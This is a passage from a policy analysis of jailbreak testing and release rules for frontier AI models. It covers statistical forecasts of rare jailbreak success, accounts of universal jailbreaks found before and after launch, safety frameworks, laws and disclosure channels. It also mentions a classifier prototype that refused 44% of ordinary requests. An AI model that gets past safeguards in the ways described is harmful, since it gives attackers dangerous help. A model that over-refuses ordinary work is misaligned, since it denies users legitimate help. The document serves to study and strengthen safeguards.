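Anthropic's 2025 tests allow a rough check of the formula. About 4,720 hours of private testing had produced no universal jailbreak, so the uniform prior would have given a 44% chance of at least one in the 3,700 hours of the public challenge, where participants did find one. But the two groups attacked different versions of the classifiers, and a single case can't show whether the formula predicts well. The formula is most useful for checking claims. A developer that reports 1,000 hours without a jailbreak and expects none in the next 9,000 must be relying on some other evidence.

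### Forecasting rare failures

Both calculations treat every failed attempt alike, although some come much closer to succeeding than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures that have not happened yet. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it refuses 99 times in 100 may work the other time. The researchers measure each prompt's chance of success, however small, in a test of 100 to 1,000 prompts.

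They then look at the ten most successful prompts and at how fast the best result improves as the number of prompts grows. For a prompt with success probability *p*, they calculate the score

−ln(−ln *p*).

The highest score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Testers can extend that line to forecast the score of the most dangerous prompt among, say, 90,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all their settings, the forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, and this one was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

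In most of these tests, success meant the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test, the researchers instead checked whether the model's answers contained a key piece of information. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would work in more than half of attempts.

A factor of ten leaves a wide range, so a forecast of one success in 1,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000. But such a forecast is much more useful than a report that 900 prompts all failed, and it can give a developer time to fix the problem. The researchers also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very likely to work, because many small chances add up.

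Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how many requests an attacker will eventually get answered by trying each one repeatedly. If *S* is the share of requests that succeed at least once in *n* attempts, they estimate the share for a larger number of attempts, *N*, as

1 − (1 − *S*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

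The exponent *α* depends on how vulnerability varies between requests, and the researchers estimate it from the small test. If an attack gets answers to 60% of requests after 100 attempts each, and *α* is 0.4, the formula predicts about 84% after 1,000 attempts each. In their experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on tests of 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

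They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one technique had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. A developer that ranks threats by a single attempt may therefore fix the wrong one first.

Both methods assume that later attacks resemble the ones in the test. Feng and colleagues warn that their estimates may change with a different set of requests, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. A developer can therefore use these methods to estimate what a thousand times as many similar attempts might achieve, but not to predict how well the institute's next technique will work.

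### Reading a fast public jailbreak

A public jailbreak soon after launch may result from poor testing, a weakness the developer had accepted, or the number of people trying. It is evidence of poor testing only if good testing would have made it less likely.

A jailbreak does count against the developer's testing when all of these are true:

- **The attack was already public.** Trying it would have cost almost nothing, so either the testers did not try it or the developer did not act on the result.
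- **It took less effort than the tests claimed to cover.** If a developer says its safeguards can withstand days of expert attack, a jailbreak that takes an expert a month is consistent with the claim. One that takes an amateur an hour is not.
- **It reached a protected domain.** The developer must have meant to block that kind of help, and the answer must go beyond what the model gives to anyone who asks.

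If any of these is missing, the jailbreak shows little about the quality of the testing, though it may still be worth fixing. If the developer described the same attack before launch, its testers did their job, and the criticism should be directed at the decision to release.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 show the difference. For Fable 5, the table uses the finding by Amazon's researchers that led to the recall.

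| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the attack already public? | Yes, it was a jailbreak for the previous model and worked unchanged | Apparently not, though asking a model to fix code is an ordinary request |
| Did it take less effort than the tests claimed to cover? | It took about 15 minutes, but DeepSeek had published no claim | Yes, far less than the "several days" of expert attack that Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand |
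| Did it reach a protected domain? | Yes, including chemical and biological weapons | Only the safety margin, where Anthropic also blocks requests that are probably harmless |

The DeepSeek result reflects very badly on the company. V4-Pro refused the direct requests from Struppek and colleagues, so DeepSeek evidently meant the model to decline them. The jailbreak doesn't contradict any claim DeepSeek made, but a developer should spend 15 minutes trying the best-known jailbreak for its last model even if it promises nothing.

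The Fable 5 finding is much weaker evidence. It suggests that Anthropic's testers had paid too little attention to simple rewordings of everyday requests. But eight other models could produce the worst output that Amazon's researchers obtained, so the finding does not show that the testers had missed a way to get dangerous help from the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were far more serious than the jailbreak problems behind Fable 5's suspension, although Callahan describes the two models' problems as similar. The security vendor Penligent points out that the institute's jailbreaks matter more than whether someone found a clever phrase that made a chatbot misbehave. The institute found them privately before launch, so anyone who judged the model only by what jailbreakers posted afterwards would have missed the most serious evidence against its safeguards.

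## Writing adversarial test results into release rules

OpenAI knew before it launched GPT-5.6 that the UK AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards in every round of testing, but no published rule determined how the company should respond. Developers' frameworks require adequate protection for dangerous models and mostly let the developer decide what is adequate. The law does little more than hold developers to those frameworks. A stronger rule would specify, before testing starts, which results stop a launch.

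### What company frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 developers. All 12 include protections for released models, and nine include conditions for halting a release. At the three leading American developers, those conditions depend on judgement:

| | What the company must show before release | Who decides | Pass mark for safeguard tests |
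|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | For known biological and chemical weapons, protections at least as strong as those of 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No number |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No published number |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A safety case for each dangerous capability level the model has reached | A corporate governance body | No published number |

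Anthropic's requirement is the most concrete. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", a standard that an outsider could in principle test. But that standard is low for 2026, since the UK AI Security Institute's program beat classifiers of that generation for about $330. The policy also has no threshold for hacking, although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and the government said it was concerned about the same ability in Fable 5.

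Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Models that needed ASL-3 protections also had to pass intensive red-teaming before general release. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now promises to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research. Otherwise, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety, but does not commit to meeting that standard on its own. Anthropic's argument for the change has some force, but every other developer could make it too.

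Anthropic kept one useful check. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the board, must also approve it. However, they approve a risk report that comes out every three to six months, and Anthropic can launch a model between reports.

OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report on how well a model's protections work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group uses this report, along with one on the model's capabilities, to judge the remaining risk. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

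Google also tests how hard its models are to jailbreak, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreak resistance separately for hacking and for chemical and biological harm. The report also assesses the model against a second set of capability levels, so Google has probably revised its framework since September 2025. Google at first withheld Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This was cautious, but without a published pass mark, nobody outside Google could predict which test result would end the restriction.

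*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as a pause, and it was often unclear who could veto a launch.

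The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good practices but a vague document scores poorly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite. But a developer that combined the best commitments of all 12 companies would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the field's immaturity can't fully explain the low scores.

### What the law requires

Laws can require developers to test a model, to publish the results, or to wait until some condition is met. Most of the current ones concentrate on the first two:

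| | Testing | Publishing | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Required, including adversarial tests | Mainly reports to the regulator | Signatories of the code wait until they themselves judge the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments at release | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Not required |

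The European rules are the strictest. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show compliance with the act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still do not need its permission to launch.

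In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a developer that promises 40 hours of expert testing and does 39 has clearly broken its promise, while one that promises "appropriate" testing can defend almost anything. A legal minimum amount of testing would remove that advantage.

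New York's legislature originally passed an act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the ban was dropped.

Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026 and had passed none. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up government evaluations and a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest in making developers wait, because they would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

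Requiring a regulator's approval before release would address the conflict of interest, since the company that profits from a launch would no longer make the final decision. But the regulator would still have to decide what to do about a universal jailbreak that took six hours to find. If the law doesn't settle that in advance, approval could depend on how well a company gets on with the government, as it may have done with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

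### How long outside testers get

A rule about expert effort is useful only if experts have time to make the effort. Michael Chen's compilation, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the periods that developers and testers have made public:

| Model | Outside tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access from four weeks before launch |
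| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, with at least two or three days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |

The EU code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of severe risks. METR's access to GPT-5 began exactly 20 business days before launch. The institute had access to Opus 4.6 for less than a sixth of that time.

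Chen's list covers only tests whose length somebody disclosed, so it may not be typical. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and Chen checked only part of it. Some testers had an earlier version of the model than the public got, and testers with a week's access may not have worked for all of it. The list also mixes tests of safeguards with tests of dangerous capabilities and of the model's own behaviour. It is decent evidence that tests of about a week are common, but poor evidence of the average length.

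When testers have access for only a short time, a missing result can also be mistaken for a good one. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time. If a release rule required only that no tester had reported a serious problem, the lack of an assessment from Apollo would have counted in the model's favour.

### Four ways to use a result

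A developer can treat a test result as a fixed bar and stop the launch if the model falls short. The main advantage is that everyone, including staff under pressure to launch, can see whether the model passed. The first version of Anthropic's policy set a similarly fixed requirement for how often the company tested its models. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The fixed deadline made the failure visible, but the company could still change it. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that a short deadline led to rushed tests.

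The best objection is that nobody knows where to set the limits. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from FAR.AI, tries out a rule with limits of 60% accuracy on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge and 20% compliance with dangerous requests. GPT-4o exceeded both, with at least 70% accuracy and 50% compliance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on the knowledge test, so it counts as less capable under the rule, but it would have exceeded a limit of 50%. FAR.AI calls the limits arbitrary and uses them only to show why a developer needs both measurements.

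Fixed thresholds also encourage developers to optimize for the test. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule that a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Eleven months later, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 at a cost of about $58 each. A developer can also pass a robustness test by blocking too many requests, as Anthropic's early prototype did when it refused 44% of ordinary traffic. A release rule that sets a robustness threshold should therefore also limit false positives.

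Another approach is to weigh risks against benefits, using the test result as one input and taking account of what people lose while they wait. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that cyber defenders have a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help them more than it helps attackers. A delay that uses up that window could leave more systems open to attack than a quick launch would.

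That is a good argument for getting the model to defenders quickly, but a weaker one for getting it to everybody. Suppose a week's delay to the public launch would leave 100 serious flaws unfixed, but vetted organisations with early access could fix 90 of them in that time. Launching a week sooner would then fix only the other ten. Developers should count those ten, which may well be in software whose volunteer maintainers will never qualify for early access, but citing all 100 exaggerates the harm of waiting.

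Weighing benefits against risks also gives the decision-maker a lot of discretion. A company about to earn billions from a model will rarely find that the benefits are too small, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether a worse jailbreak would have changed it. Publishing the estimates of both would help, and Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to explain why the benefits justify the risks.

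Comparing a model with those already available measures what the release changes. The objection, as in the Fable 5 dispute, is that the baseline rises with each release. Stelling and colleagues warn of this because several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors.

One way to stop the baseline from drifting is to fix its date. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example. But a comparison with a fixed date becomes less useful over time. By 2030, a model may give far more help than the tools of 2021 but no more than a model anyone can download for free. A developer can reasonably use the old baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and the current one to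 decide whether withholding it would do any good.

The last approach is to build the results into a safety case. If the case depends on the developer banning attackers within a day, a reviewer can ask for evidence of how quickly it bans them. With only a list of test scores, the reviewer couldn't tell that this evidence was missing. A safety case can also support releasing a model with weak safeguards but limited abilities, which a fixed bar for robustness would reject.

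Safety cases take skill and time to write, and a poor assumption can go unnoticed in a persuasive document. OpenAI says it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The company also writes the case for its own product, so reviewers need enough access to look for evidence against it.

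The most promising combination is a safety case that includes a few fixed thresholds for things testers can measure, such as the time experts need to find a jailbreak. The developer would still have to judge how much protection a particular model needs, but would have to do so before seeing the test results.

### A worked rule

The following rule is an illustration for a hosted model that could give serious help with hacking or weapons if its safeguards failed. A developer would apply it separately to each dangerous subject, and may open the model to the public when all five conditions hold:

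1. No publicly known attack gets forbidden help from the final version.
2. Outside experts spend 40 hours attacking the final version and find no universal jailbreak.
3. After any fix, outside experts replay the old attack and then search for new ones for another 40 hours.
4. When testers attack from ordinary accounts, the developer cuts them off within 24 hours of their first forbidden answer.
5. A named person other than the chief executive can stop the launch.

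The first condition is cheap to check and catches neglect like DeepSeek's.

The second needs a closer look, because luck affects how long a search takes. If experts find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, once every *m* hours on average, the chance that they find none in 40 hours is

e^(−40/*m*).

A system that experts break in six hours on average would pass a 40-hour test about once in 800 tries. One that takes them 40 hours would pass 37% of the time, and one that takes 400 hours would pass 90% of the time. The test is good at rejecting very weak safeguards, but a pass does not show that attackers will need at least 40 hours on average. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 120 hours of testing without a break, because e^(−120/40) is about 5%. One expert could do this in 15 working days, which fits within the 20 business days in the EU code.

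Developers must also report every round of testing. A system that passes 37% of the time has about a 75% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if nobody improves it in between. A developer that keeps testing until the system passes could present a lucky result as an improvement.

A rule like this gives developers a strong incentive to hire weak testers. If the average time to a jailbreak is 40 hours for the best team and 400 for a mediocre one, choosing the mediocre team raises the chance of passing from 37% to 90%. So someone other than the developer should have a say in choosing the testers. A test that nobody ran should count as a failure. The testers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as forbidden help and who judges it. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the models' ranking depended partly on how many of the five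 judges had to agree.

The third condition requires outside testers because a company's own staff may look only for flaws similar to the one they have just fixed. OpenAI now has assessors from four organisations working inside the company, and they could do the retesting if they had enough access to the final model and the right to publish a failure.

The 24-hour limit in the fourth condition is a compromise. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon may need help for weeks, so a ban after one day would deny them most of it. But a hacker can do a lot of damage in an afternoon, so the limit for long hacking tasks should probably be an hour or two. Developers usually exempt testers' accounts from bans when they want them to find as many jailbreaks as possible, but they must not do so for this part of the test.

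The fifth condition ensures that somebody is responsible for a bad result. A committee that only advises can be right and still be overruled by people whose main concern is the launch date.

### Three launches under the rule

The table applies the rule to hacking, using what OpenAI, Anthropic and their testers have published.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
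| 1. No public attack works | Probably met, but the evidence came after launch | Probably met, but the evidence came after launch | Met for single-message requests, since 30 public jailbreaks failed |
| 2. No universal jailbreak in 40 hours | Failed in six hours before the fixes; unknown for the final version | Failed in every round, often within hours | Unknown, because the institute had less than three days |
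| 3. Outsiders retest the fixes | Not met, because of a configuration problem | Not met for the final fixes | Unknown |
| 4. Attackers lose access within 24 hours | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 5. A named person can stop the launch | Not met in the published framework | Not met in the published framework | Probably met on paper |

The first-row entries for the two OpenAI models rely on FAR.AI's search of known techniques, which can't show that every public attack fails.

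If a universal jailbreak only has to produce single answers, Fable 5 failed the second condition, because the institute's first jailbreak did that. If it has to work on long tasks, Fable 5's result is unknown.

Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving deployment decisions, but it has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. It also has no hacking threshold, so the officer's authority over weak safeguards is less clear for hacking than for biological risks. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

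None of the three models passes on the published evidence, but the rule would have affected them differently. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have had to give the institute a working copy of the repaired system and another week. The rule would have required about the same for Fable 5, so that the institute could finish its attack. These delays are short compared with the many months the companies had spent developing the models.

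GPT-5.6 is the hard case for this rule because the institute found new universal jailbreaks after each repair, which might have kept the model in its limited preview for months. OpenAI could answer that Sol's limited abilities made a jailbreak tolerable, and it had good evidence for this in the case of attacks on well-defended targets. A reasonable rule would allow an exception on those grounds if the developer published its argument and a named person signed it. The exception would have been difficult to justify for attacks on small companies with weak security, because the institute judged Sol able to attack their networks. OpenAI could have restricted long hacking tasks to vetted users and released the rest, but that would have worked only if the institute's jailbreaks could not also get past the restriction.

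The unknowns in the fourth row are the most important to fill in. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on catching attackers after the first safeguards fail, so each presumably has some idea how long that takes. If they published a typical time, attackers would learn very little, and outsiders could judge a large part of the case for release.

### Reporting jailbreaks after release

The rule would not have prevented the recall of Fable 5. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak after launch, and it was neither public nor universal. A release rule therefore also needs to give outsiders a way to report what they find and to state in advance which findings justify withdrawing a model.

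Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that the channels for reporting jailbreaks worked poorly. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme. Google directed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method and do not guarantee a reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

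OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. A researcher who finds that the same attack works on two companies' models may not be free to tell the second company. Each company grades the reports itself, using criteria that researchers can't see, and has an interest in rating them as minor.

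Legal liability may also make a company reluctant to acknowledge a dangerous flaw, because a written report of it could later help someone prove negligence. The same incentive discourages thorough testing before launch, because it produces a longer record of known weaknesses. A law could reduce this incentive by making prompt repair a defence and by treating a company as negligent if it missed a flaw because it did too little testing.

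Anthropic's newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5 is much better. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on the timing, and report it to other companies. But it pays nothing, and it opened only after the recall. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to offer year-round channels for all dangerous subjects, with published grading criteria. The agreements they propose would still keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

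They also propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them consistently, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers could publish after developers had had reasonable time to make repairs. The clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took. These figures would supply much of the evidence missing from the table above. Software security has had a comparable body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process.

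Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how the industry organises this work. A more serious weakness of the proposal is that a central store of unrepaired jailbreaks would attract thieves. The clearing house would need excellent security and should delete working attacks when it no longer needs them. On balance, the clearing house would still be an improvement, because researchers who have no acceptable way to report a jailbreak sometimes post it on social media.

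The Amazon finding shows what can happen without such a body. The government heard of it in passing on a phone call and a day later demanded that the model be withdrawn, before anyone had agreed on how serious the jailbreak was.

### When to withdraw a model

A trigger for withdrawal should depend on what the jailbreak provides and how quickly the developer can stop it. One workable version has four steps:

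1. An outside body reproduces the jailbreak and checks whether it gives help that ordinary users could not get from other models on the day of the launch.
2. If it does, the developer has 24 hours to block it.
3. If the developer can't, it sends all requests on that subject to a weaker model.
4. It takes the whole model offline only if it can't isolate the subject, or if a universal jailbreak is already circulating and the weaker model doesn't contain the danger.

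The developer restores full access after outside experts have tried and failed to break the repaired version. An agreed severity scale, such as the one Anthropic drafted after the recall, could speed up the first step. The comparison uses models available on launch day so that the standard doesn't loosen as competitors release stronger ones.

Existing law doesn't provide such a trigger. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition mostly covers harm that has already happened and doesn't include a jailbreak that a tester finds before it causes harm. The European Commission can restrict a model, but its power is general, so developers and testers can't know in advance which findings would lead the Commission to use it.

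On the published evidence, the Amazon finding would have stopped at the first step, because eight other models could produce the same exploit. The outside body should also have tried the technique on harder flaws, which might have changed that result. A few days would probably have been enough. If one of the institute's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 had leaked, OpenAI would have had a day to block it before having to send hacking requests to a weaker model.
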